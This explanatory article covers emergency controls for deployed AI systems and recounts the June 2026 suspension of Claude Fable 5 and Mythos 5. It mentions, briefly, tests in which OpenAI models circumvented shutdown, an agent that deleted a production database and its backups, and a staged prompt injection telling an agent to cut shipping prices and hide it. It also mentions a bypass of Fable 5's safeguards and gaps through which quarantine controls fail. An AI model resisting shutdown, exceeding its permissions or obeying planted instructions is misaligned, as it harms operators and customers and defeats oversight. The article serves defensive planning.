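# Kill switches, filter overrides and template quarantine: emergency controls for deployed AI systems

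## What an emergency control acts on

Emergency controls for deployed AI systems are set up in advance so that operators can quickly limit a running product without building and releasing new software. Operators of a chatbot, coding assistant or automated claims handler can use them to stop the whole service, turn off one function, return to an earlier version, disable a filter that blocks the wrong things, or withdraw a harmful prompt or stored reply.

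Three parties may hold such a control: the developer, which trains the AI model; the cloud host, which runs it on its servers; and the deployer, a business or public body that builds a product on the model and offers it to users. Google is all three for its Gemini app. A furniture shop with a chat assistant on its website is usually only the deployer, and what it can switch off in an emergency depends on which parts of the product it controls.

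The controls have to work before anyone understands the fault. According to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a weak spot in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful answers before anyone reviews one. Engineers may never trace the fault to a single defect, because it can arise from how training data, retrieved text and a user's question combine. So they limit the product first, then investigate.

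### The path of one message

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant whether they can return a sofa after 40 days. The app, here a chat window, sends the message to a gateway, the server that checks accounts, counts requests and routes them. An input filter then examines the text. A filter is a component outside the main model that blocks, alters or flags inputs or outputs. It can use a word list, rules or a classifier, which is a smaller model that sorts text into categories.

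Next the product assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions), earlier turns of the conversation, and documents retrieved from the shop's files, such as the returns policy. The model may call a tool before it answers, which connects it to other software that can look up the order or issue a refund. An output filter checks the result. For some questions the product instead sends a response template, which is stored text used as is or with details filled in. The product may also answer a repeated question from a cache of recent answers, without calling the model. Finally, it saves the exchange to a conversation store, and parts of it may come back as "memory" in later chats.

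The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written by an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, matches containment to the parts a product has. A bare model calls for stricter input checks and content filtering, a product with memory for a memory reset, one that retrieves documents for quarantine of the data source, and an agent (a system that acts through tools) for disabling those tools. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends finer cuts, down to a single document or a single access token. In the order of the path, the switches and their usual holders are these:

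| Part | What an administrator can do in an emergency | Usual holder of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| App | Hide the assistant, or offer it to a smaller group | Deployer |
| Gateway | Block accounts or addresses, cap requests, cut the route to the model | Deployer, or the host of the gateway |
| Input filter | Tighten, loosen, revert or disable it | Deployer, within limits the cloud host sets |
| System prompt | Restore an earlier version | Deployer |
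| Retrieved documents | Disconnect a source, or block one document | Deployer |
| Model | Stop serving it, or serve an earlier version | Developer or cloud host; the deployer can only stop calling it or choose another |
| Tools | Disable them, make them read-only, require human approval, revoke tokens | Deployer, and the owner of the connected software |
| Output filter | Tighten, loosen, revert or disable it | Deployer, within limits the cloud host sets |
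| Response templates | Take one out of use | Deployer |
| Cache | Empty it | Deployer or cloud host |
| Conversation store | Reset memory, isolate a session | Deployer |

The division of control is least obvious for filters. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how classifiers on its Azure cloud check both prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The deployer chooses, separately for prompts and answers, whether blocking starts at low, medium or high severity. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft must approve a customer before it can turn the filters off or have them label content without blocking it. A shop whose filter suddenly rejects harmless questions can therefore loosen it within minutes, but can switch it off only if it already has Microsoft's approval.

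MuleSoft's manual *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a different split, in a gateway product that sends text to Amazon's filtering service. The filter's rules are stored in the customer's Amazon account, while the gateway has separate settings for checking prompts and checking answers. Two administrators in different departments could each change what the filter does without the other noticing.

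Tightening an output filter may also have less effect than expected, because many assistants stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it. The MuleSoft gateway does not check streamed answers. Microsoft's Azure does, but it sends each segment to the user once it is complete and stops only when it detects something harmful, so the user may already have read the start of a bad answer. In an incident, the shop may have to turn off streaming as well.

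Stopping the model can leave the harm in place too. A cache or template can keep supplying a bad answer while the model is off, and a bad instruction in the conversation store can take effect again when the model restarts. The Coalition for Secure AI lists poisoned memory as a separate threat because it changes an agent's behaviour over the long term. The Coalition makes deployers responsible for prompts, context, application-level filtering and incident detection, and developers and hosts responsible for the model's robustness, the servers and standard guardrails. That division seems about right for the sofa question. If the answer is wrong because the shop left an old returns policy in its files, the developer cannot see or remove the document.

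### Telling the controls apart

A kill switch stops a whole model, product or agent from serving or acting. A feature flag is a setting, read while the software runs, that turns one function on or off without a new release. One action can do both. *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, covers a switch that turns off the AI component while the rest of the system keeps running, as when a driver turns off driver assistance and steers by hand. This switch is a kill switch because it stops the whole AI, and also a feature flag because the AI is only one function of the car. The fallback is whatever users get while the model or function is off, such as an older model, a fixed message or a person.

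Rollback replaces the current version of a model, prompt or filter with an earlier one, whereas a kill switch turns it off. Cloudflare used rollback to recover from an outage on 18 November 2025. Its network handles traffic for many websites, and one of its filters uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A database change made the filter's configuration file grow past a limit of 200 entries, which crashed the software that routes traffic. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring service, listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. According to Cloudflare (2025), errors reached customers from 11:28 UTC, engineers turned to restoring an earlier file at 13:37, and a good file was in place worldwide by 14:30.

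That was a rollback, which depended on having a working version and knowing which file to replace. Cloudflare afterwards promised repairs that included "enabling more global kill switches for features". With such a switch on the bot filter, engineers could have turned the filter off without a good file, if they were willing to go without bot scores for a few hours.

A filter override is an administrator's decision to disable, loosen, narrow or revert one filter while the others keep working. It differs from a permanent policy change in its purpose and in being temporary, though it becomes policy by default if nobody ends it. Microsoft recommends blocking known bad inputs and restricting access in the first hour, widening the block to related variants within 24 hours, and repairing the classifier or model over the following days and weeks. Lists of blocked or allowed phrases are "triage tools,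 not durable solutions", for use in the early hours.

The meanings of "override" and "fallback" vary. In CSIRO's pattern, an "override" is a person's rejection of one decision by the AI, such as a driver ignoring a navigation system's route, and "fallback" means returning the system to its state before the decision. Administrators who borrow another organisation's plan should check how it defines these terms.

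Template quarantine takes a response template or prompt out of use while keeping a sealed copy for investigation. Deleting it would also stop the harm but would destroy the evidence. Preserving evidence matters more for AI than for most software because a model will generally not produce the same output twice from the same input, so investigators cannot count on recreating what a user saw. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore asks responders to make forensic copies before they begin containment.

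Any of these controls can be triggered by a person or automatically. An automatic circuit breaker is a rule that triggers a control when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example when an agent issues more than a set number of refunds in an hour. Cloudflare already had a similar rule for software releases, which automatically starts a rollback if a release fails its health checks at any stage. The changes behind its outage skipped those stages because they were configuration changes, which went out to the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the company's decision to put configuration through the same process. Filter settings, feature flags and system prompts are all configuration in this sense, so an emergency control can itself spread a mistake very fast.

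### When the filter itself breaks

A filter that stops working either fails open, letting all traffic through, or fails closed, blocking all of it.

Azure's content filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and attaches an error message to the result. Unless the deployer's code checks for that message, nobody learns that the request went unfiltered.

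Cloudflare's bot filter failed closed, and customers' visitors saw error pages. Cloudflare later judged that the network should have let traffic through with a default score. For customers on an older version of the software, the filter gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot, instead of stopping traffic. Sites with rules against bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. Each refusal was a false positive, meaning the filter blocked a harmless request. A broken filter may thus keep running and give wrong answers, and a fail-open or fail-closed setting doesn't help unless something detects that the filter has broken.

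The right default depends on what the filter guards against. A website that loses bot scores for an hour gets some unwanted traffic, but losing a self-harm filter for that long could harm a user far more than an error message would. MuleSoft's gateway rejects requests when Amazon's service does not respond, unless an administrator has enabled the fail-open setting.

A kill switch can also fail closed. In September 2026, Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported a suggestion from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that data-center chips should run only while they receive a regular keep-alive message. Withholding the message would stop a chip without anyone having to reach it, but a fault in the messaging system would stop healthy products too.

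### Five classes of deployment correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the fullest catalogue of ways to restrict a model after release, as part of a four-stage plan for responding to incidents. The paper, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is addressed to developers of the most capable models and focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen.

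| Class | What it limits | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Who may use the model | Blocklists; allowlists that keep chosen users connected |
| Access frequency limits | How much they may use it | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on users, or on applications built on the model |
| Capability or feature restrictions | What the model can do | Less text per request, session resets, no further training by users, output filtering, removal of a dangerous capability, limits on autonomy |
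| Use-case restrictions | What people may use it for | Bans on high-stakes applications, narrower versions of the model, limits on tools |
| Shutdown | Whether it runs at all | Removal from the market, powering off, decommissioning, a moratorium until an independent review |

Some forms of shutdown are much easier for a company to undo than others. A company can return a model to the market the day after removing it, but decommissioning may include destroying the model and its data.

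O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to combine the classes, and illustrate this with two invented incidents. In the first, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical, and some of these agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except an allowlist of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to develop ways past another company's filters, and that company's model gives out dangerous biological instructions. The company considers keeping its trusted customers connected, but withdraws the model completely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

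The milder classes matter because shutting down a system causes more disruption the longer it has been deployed. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products could have depended on either by then. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model once it is part of many customers' systems.

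The catalogue has gaps for the administrator of an ordinary product. Every class restricts something, so the catalogue has no place for a filter override, which often restores service that a faulty filter has cut off. It also doesn't cover bad templates or system prompts. It lists rollback as something to offer customers during a restriction, not as a separate class. Removing a dangerous capability usually means training the model further, which is a repair and too slow to count as an emergency control.

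O'Brien and colleagues themselves state a more basic limit. The corrections work only where the developer, or another company upstream of the user, controls access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it, people can copy them to their own machines, and the restrictions become "largely unenforceable". The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a partner company holds a copy of the weights. A shop that runs an openly released model on its own server can still stop that server at any time, but nobody can stop all the other copies.

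### Levels, owners and the size of the cut

If the developer cannot act, someone else along the chain may be able to. *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers this possibility. They wrote it for policymakers when American lawmakers were proposing to make kill switches compulsory.

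Their scheme starts from intervention levels, which range from chips and buildings to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the people with the technical means to shut the system down at that level. An owner need not have developed the technology or even own it. For example, a cloud company can cut off a customer's server even if it didn't train the model running on it.

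At every level, the available actions range from narrow to broad. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections among many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Broad actions cause more collateral damage, though some incidents may justify them. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad actions at once, by owners who have never dealt with each other. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation made a similar distinction to Hall, calling a local cutoff trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one nearly impossible.

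According to Feldgoise and colleagues, choosing among the actions requires finding out where the incident originates, who owns the mechanism that could stop it, how to reach that owner, and how to verify that the mechanism worked. How much to cut off depends on which mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, can halt the incident with the least disruption.

An emergency control should stop the harm and disrupt as little else as possible. If a furniture shop's assistant misstates the returns period because of one outdated document, blocking that document is enough, and closing the chat would needlessly cut off every other customer. If the assistant is paying out refunds that nobody requested, and nobody yet knows why, blocking a document would disrupt less than disabling the refund tool but may not stop the payments. The shop should disable the tool, and leave the rest of the assistant running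 if the payments stop.

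## Switching off a whole model or product

Narrow cuts don't always work. The fault may lie in the model itself, engineers may be unable to find it, or the law may forbid anyone to offer the model. The operator then has to stop all of it. For the furniture shop, with one chat window on one website, that can be a single setting at the gateway. A model that other companies have built into their own products takes more work. A complete stop has seven steps:

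1. Refuse new requests at the gateway.
2. Let running requests finish, or cut them off.
3. Close every other channel, including the app, the programming interface (through which other companies' software calls the model) and partner clouds.
4. Revoke the credentials of agents.
5. Settle the actions that agents have left half finished.
6. Start the fallback.
7. Verify that nothing still answers.

Different people can work on several steps at once, but refusing new requests comes first because it is quick and stops most of the harm. Tracking down every credential may take hours.

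### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had to make such a stop in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

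Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts had led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts of what happened next differ. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously mentioned a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after he refused. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

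Anthropic received an export control directive, a legal order to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

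The order's terms would have let American citizens keep using both models. O'Brien and colleagues would call this a user-based restriction, which is much milder than a shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a person is, and a payment card shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship. To exclude every foreigner, the company had to disable both models for all customers.

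An operator can restrict a product by a user trait only if it already knows that trait for each user. Anthropic had imposed a far narrower restriction shortly before, when it revoked one global telecom company's access to Mythos after the White House objected to a foreign user's ties to the Chinese Communist Party. It could do this because it admitted Mythos customers one by one and knew who they were. A company that may have to block minors, or customers in one country, needs to have each user's age or country on file before the emergency.

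Anthropic left all its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, the one most customers would fall back on. The shutdown had taken one evening, but the suspended models returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations (roughly 100, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique. On July 1, after more than eighteen days away, Fable 5 was back for users worldwide in Anthropic's own products, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds followed. Subscribers on the main paid plans could at first use up to half of their weekly allowance on it.

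### Refusing requests and closing the channels

The gateway checks each new request against a list of what may run and refuses requests for anything not on it. Large services keep copies of the list on many servers because checking a central server every time would be slow. A server with an old copy keeps accepting requests for a model or product that has been switched off until the copy refreshes.

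OpenAI has measured how long it takes to stop a job in its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch of the same name for the company's internal jobs, such as training runs and tests of new models. When staff or an automatic monitor decide to stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a full stop can take up to 35 seconds because of a cache in the permission check, and that OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or someone shuts it off or tampers with it, the jobs get no more output until it is working again. It doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services, which have their own emergency shutdowns.

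The error returned to the calling software should also make clear that the model is gone. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), a notice from a company that resells access to AI models, reproduces the error its customers received when Fable 5 disappeared from Amazon's cloud. It was code 500, the general code for a server fault, with the advice "Try your request again." The calling software had already tried three times. Such retries multiply the traffic while engineers are trying to see whether the stop has worked, and they lead customers to look for a bug in their own code. A better error would include the reason, a warning that retrying won't help and the name of a substitute.

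When operators switch off a model, they have to decide whether to let running requests finish or cut them off. Engineers usually prefer to let them finish, which they call draining, because a half-written answer is annoying and a half-written file may be useless. Draining takes a minute or so for a chatbot but may take hours for agents. If the outputs are causing harm, the operator has to cut the requests off. This is easiest where the gateway checks permission at every call to the model. If it checks only when a session begins, an agent that started work before the stop can continue for hours.

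The other channels are harder to switch off because other companies operate many of them. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it posted its notice at 8:50 pm Washington time, about three and a half hours after the directive arrived, according to a status-page copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon posted a notice 36 minutes later, telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The actual cut-offs may have come before the notices.

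Other companies also offered the model in their own products. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, had announced Fable 5 for its Copilot coding assistant on the day of the model's release. It offered the model in ten places, including its website, phone app, a command-line tool and several code editors. On June 12 it suspended the model in all of them and left the other Claude models available.

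GitHub's rival GitLab was slower to adapt. Customers could still select Fable 5 in GitLab's chat, and everyone who did got an error. GitLab's public incident record, *Duo* (2026), attributes sustained high error rates in several GitLab services to these attempts. Engineers stopped the errors by releasing a fix that removed the model from the product. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, a web-hosting company whose AI gateway passes requests to several developers, told its customers at 4:25 am that requests for Fable 5 were failing. This was more than seven and a half hours after Anthropic's notice.

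Anthropic's switch worked even where a downstream company did nothing, though that company's customers saw unexplained failures. GitLab's fix required new code, but a feature flag for each model in the menu would have let its staff hide Fable 5 in minutes.

### Revoking credentials

A chatbot stops responding when its model is switched off. An agent can do more damage because it also holds credentials. These are usually tokens, strings of characters that other software accepts as proof that the agent may read a file, issue a refund or send an email. The tokens stay valid after the model is stopped. If the agent's software automatically switches to a fallback model, the agent keeps working with the same tokens. This is helpful when the model was stopped for a legal reason, as with Fable 5. But if the agent was misbehaving because of a planted instruction, it may resume the same work with the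 new model.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, lets administrators manually disable an agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that issues its tokens. Once all three are off, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but the ones it already has keep working until they expire or an administrator revokes them. An administrator who disables all three but doesn't revoke existing tokens could therefore believe the agent is cut off while it is still acting, for example by paying refunds.

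Replacing a secret doesn't necessarily cancel the old one. When administrators routinely "rotate" secrets, the old and new ones both work for a while so that software doesn't break during the change. Under the procedure in Cisco's *Rotate and Revoke Secrets for the Agent Principal*, the old secret stays valid for 30 days unless the administrator shortens that period or revokes the secret immediately. In an emergency, an overlap that long would leave the old secret working when it needs to be cut off at once.

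Revocation is faster in the product that Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes. Revoking a client (a program with permission to connect) ends all its connections at once, and its tokens fail at the next validation. A service that validates tokens on every call will therefore refuse the agent immediately, but one that caches an earlier approval may continue to let it in for some time.

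NHIMG, a publisher that specialises in the identities of software and AI agents, recommends starting with the narrowest reliable switch and working outwards. The administrator revokes the agent's token, disables the connector it uses, invalidates any sessions it opened in other systems, and clears credentials that supporting software has cached. NHIMG warns that many security teams discover leftover access only after the agent has completed a second task through a delegated path. The furniture shop's agent, for example, might have passed a task to the delivery company's agent, which has separate credentials and keeps working after the shop revokes its own agent's access. NHIMG adds in a separate guide that the sequence also tends to fail when an agent works across several online services that each manage their own tokens. No single switch covers all of these services, so somebody has to keep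 a list of them.

### Half-finished actions

Suppose the shop stops its agent in the middle of a refund. The agent may have told the bank to pay but not yet marked the order as refunded, so the customer may be paid twice when the agent restarts or an employee takes over the queue. Or the agent may have marked the order as refunded before telling the bank to pay, in which case the customer gets nothing.

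Documentation for stop buttons rarely covers what happens to work in progress. AgentValet's *Suspend all agents*, a guide from a small vendor, is unusually specific. One click suspends every agent in the account, calls under way fail at the next request, and actions waiting for a person's approval expire. Expired actions are safe because they never happened, but interrupted calls are harder to deal with, since the other system may have carried out the last instruction before the next one failed.

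To settle these cases, staff go through the agent's log and check the receiving system's records. They can cancel actions that are still in the queue. If an action went out without a reply, they have to check the bank or the order system before anyone repeats it. If it was completed, they must decide whether to reverse it. ServiceNow, whose software runs business workflows for large companies, demonstrated a switch that does part of this. In a staged attack, an agent received a hidden instruction to set shipping to one dollar and leave no record. One button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across every system it had used and opened a top-priority incident, as Lichtenberg reported in *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (2026).

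The nine seconds in that title refer to a real case that ServiceNow's chief executive described to the audience. An agent with elevated permissions deleted a company's production database, along with customer records, reservations and every backup. No person could have reviewed an alert and pressed a button in that time. Control Room, which can take up to 35 seconds, would also have been too late. A kill switch limits damage that builds up over minutes or hours, but a company has to guard against a single irreversible action by setting permissions beforehand, for example by denying the agent the right to delete backups.

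### Starting the fallback

GitLab's customers had to choose another model by hand, both before and after the fix. This is the simplest kind of fallback, and it may be enough for programmers who know the models. A customer in the furniture shop's chat window can't choose a model and may not know that there is one, so the system has to switch models automatically.

Automatic switching is also risky because prompts and filters that a deployer has tuned for one model can behave differently with another. If nobody announces the change, users will blame the product. Since Fable 5's return, Anthropic has handled a smaller version of this problem sensibly. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

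O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers define fallbacks with their customers in advance and reserve the right to restrict or withdraw a model in their contracts. In one of their invented incidents, the developer announces the withdrawal through all its channels and helps safety-critical customers first, switching them to less capable systems or to human operators. Giving these customers priority seems right, because an emergency dispatcher can't wait in a support queue. McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that customers also need their own plan for a supplier's shutdown.

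A fallback from the same supplier can fail for the same reasons as the original. While Fable 5 was suspended, its natural replacement, Opus 4.8, also had problems. A status history copied by IsDown (2026) lists errors on Opus 4.8 beginning 73 minutes after the suspension notice. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another 42 minutes of errors on the night of June 16, California time. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes an outage that hit several Claude models at once on June 23.

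Large AI services have faults fairly often, which is probably enough to explain the Opus 4.8 failure. None of these sources connects it to a rush of displaced Fable 5 users, and *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (Anthropic, 2026) records an earlier 43-minute failure on June 6, three days before Fable 5's public release. A deployer that lost Fable 5 and relied on Opus 4.8 was protected against an order about one model, but was still exposed to anything that could go wrong at Anthropic.

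### Verifying that nothing still answers

After the shutdown, someone should send a test request through every channel from an ordinary customer's account, since administrators' accounts often have extra access. The tests should include older names for the model that customers' software may still use. A new question is best, because a cache could answer a common one even when the model is off. For agents, the test is whether a revoked token still grants access to anything.

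The number of successful answers from a stopped model should be zero, and this is a better check on the stop than the error rate. At GitLab, a high error rate meant that the supplier's stop had worked but GitLab had not yet removed the model from its own product. Once GitLab removed it, the errors fell and the alerts cleared, although Fable 5 was still unavailable. A falling error rate could also mean that the model is answering again.

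Incident labels can mislead customers in a similar way. Netlify marked its Fable 5 incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before the model returned.

Operators also have to repeat the check, because a model can come back online after it is switched off. Data centers commonly run software that restarts any server that goes down. If an operator switches off a server without disabling the automatic restart, the model may be running again a few minutes later. A routine update can also restore an old list of permitted models.

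### Stopping a request, a session, an agent or an account

Most emergencies with agents don't call for stopping the model, which may be serving thousands of other users perfectly well. MuleSoft, which belongs to the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Its operators can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Applied to the furniture shop, the four choices might look like this:

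| What the operator stops | What keeps running | When it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The rest of the conversation | The agent tries to refund the same order twice |
| One session | The agent's work for other customers | A customer has slipped hidden instructions into one conversation |
| One agent | The shop's other agents | The refund agent is paying people who asked for nothing |
| The whole account | Nothing that depends on the account | Someone has stolen a key, and nobody knows which agents it controls |

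MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains how to stop a single agent. The agent reaches its model through a gateway called a proxy. The administrator applies two policies to each proxy in advance. The first checks traffic for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra permissions, hidden instructions, or anything else the administrator describes, and flags the agent responsible. The second blocks an agent once an administrator decides to quarantine it.

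A human administrator opens the list of flagged agents, reads the event history, and either quarantines the agent or clears its flags. Quarantine takes effect at once, and the administrator can reverse it within seconds if the alarm was false. A log records who acted, when, and on which agent.

Several settings can disable these controls without warning. The monitoring policy forwards every request and detects nothing until someone adds at least one rule. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem. Both policies must read the agent's identity from the same field, and the blocking policy compares identities character by character, so a mismatch would leave the flagged agent running. The block also works only on proxies where someone has applied it, so an agent that can reach a model through a forgotten proxy or with its own key would keep running.

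Axios reported the company's assurance that the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". It should hold on every route the gateway covers, but may not hold on others. The manual describes cutting an agent off from its model, so that it can't work out a next step. Work the agent has already handed to other software will continue, and tokens for those other systems must be revoked separately.

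OpenAI has built a monitor that can pause a single session of a long-running agent. According to OpenAI, it follows everything the agent does in the session, looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit, and can pause the agent and alert the user. The user then reviews the work and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. Pausing loses much less than cancelling, so more false alarms are tolerable. However, the control depends on the user's judgement, and a user who wants the task done may let the agent continue without checking the work properly.

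Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four act autonomously but have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all agents or withdraw the deployment, so a customer with one faulty agent has to shut down the working ones as well. Two of the five browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, gave users no way to step in before the task was finished.

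The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, and includes no tests of the switches. Some documented switches may therefore work badly. Others may exist without documentation, though these would be of little use to an administrator in an emergency. The findings are also almost a year old, and vendors have since begun to advertise kill switches as products.

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Palisade Research, for example, found OpenAI models that sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions to allow it. An agent may therefore disobey a stop command typed into its conversation, and even a well-behaved model may miss one in the middle of a long task. The switch belongs in a system that the agent's credentials don't allow it to change, such as the gateway, the login system or the server that runs the model. Otherwise,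 an agent with broad administrative rights could remove its own block because it was an obstacle to some unrelated task.

### When other products depend on the model

O'Brien and colleagues predict that companies will hesitate to withdraw a widely used model because of the harm to customers. A shutdown can break customers' applications and lead customers to switch to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Few customers faced such harm when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 for posting toxic messages, or when Meta withdrew Galactica, a scientific text model that generated false information, in 2022.

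Fable 5 went offline three days after its release, as Galactica had, but GitHub, GitLab, Netlify and at least one reseller had already built it into their services. Nolan quotes the member of parliament Al Carns as saying that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that by Sunday, June 14, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, had signed a letter asking the US government to lift the ban. Time since release is no longer a good measure of how much customers depend on a model, because products now add new models on the day they appear.

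The technical work wasn't especially hard, since Anthropic and Amazon both posted their notices the same evening. Most customers seem to have suffered only modest harm. GitLab classed its incident as severity 3, on a scale where 1 is the worst. Programmers who lost access to Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, which many of them had been using until that week.

Security teams with access to Mythos lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that many of them were using it to find vulnerabilities and test defences before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at this work than any other model, so a substitute would have been weaker. Gloster also expected a blunt restriction to slow software patching and push people into less transparent workarounds. The harm from a shutdown seems to depend heavily on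 whether customers have something nearly as good to switch to, which a few hundred users may lack even when millions of others have it.

The episode is weaker evidence on whether companies hesitate, because the government forced the shutdown. We can't tell from it what Anthropic would have done about a comparable fault that it took seriously. Anthropic did object to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. Its main argument was that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the number of people affected was evidently part of its reasoning. This fits the prediction that companies hesitate, but doesn't prove it.

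Customers normally get time to adapt before a model is withdrawn. On July 31, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six models from Copilot on September 1, and named at least one replacement for each. It kept one of the six available to individual subscribers who had paid for a year. Fable 5's customers had no notice, and neither they nor Anthropic could say when the model would return.

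The dependence is also concentrated on a few suppliers. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and they warn of single points of failure. Only nine of the 30 agents explicitly let customers choose among suppliers. HubSpot's agent supports only OpenAI's models and picks one automatically. After the suspension, Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, drew the same conclusion about countries, saying that those who control the infrastructure others rely on can unplug it.

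If the platform allows it, a deployer can keep a second supplier's model configured, with its prompts and filters already tested, and send a small share of ordinary traffic through it to find faults early. This costs money and duplicates work, and it may not be worth it for the furniture shop, which could get through eighteen days with a fixed message and a phone number, provided someone is there to answer.

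## Keeping user data and evidence when the service stops

The furniture shop might manage without its assistant for eighteen days, but its customers will still want their old chats, which may contain a delivery date, photographs of a damaged sofa or a promised refund. The model keeps no record of a conversation between messages. The chats are in the product's conversation store, which an operator can leave running after switching off the model.

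Retention periods differ even within one supplier's service. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or a chosen expiry date passes, while the results of batch jobs (large sets of requests that run together) last 29 days. The message threads feature holds a conversation only in memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use. A company that relies on threads without saving its own copies would lose those conversations in almost any shutdown.

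Decommissioning a service may destroy its data, so the company should first give users time to export what they want and should check whether anyone needs the records as evidence. A suspension should leave all stored data intact.

### Read-only access, export and restore

In read-only mode, users can log in, open old conversations and download files, but can't send new messages. The gateway blocks calls to the model but still passes on requests to read the conversation store. Administrators also have to stop background jobs that change records, such as those that condense old chats into "memory". The service should still add entries to the access log and delete data when users ask.

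Users may also want to take their data elsewhere. Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to receive, in a common, machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company, if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. An export tool that runs on the same servers as the chat will stop working when those servers go down, so it needs separate servers. It should also be able to handle many requests at once, since many users will ask for a copy if they fear the service won't return.

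During an outage, the operator should pause timers that automatically delete results after a fixed period. If a whole service is down for eighteen days, batch results that were already two weeks old will pass a 29-day limit before their owner can fetch them. A timer that started because a user pressed "delete" should normally keep running. OpenAI removes a deleted ChatGPT chat from the user's account immediately and from its own systems within 30 days, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Pausing that timer breaks a promise to the user, so the operator needs a legal reason to do it.

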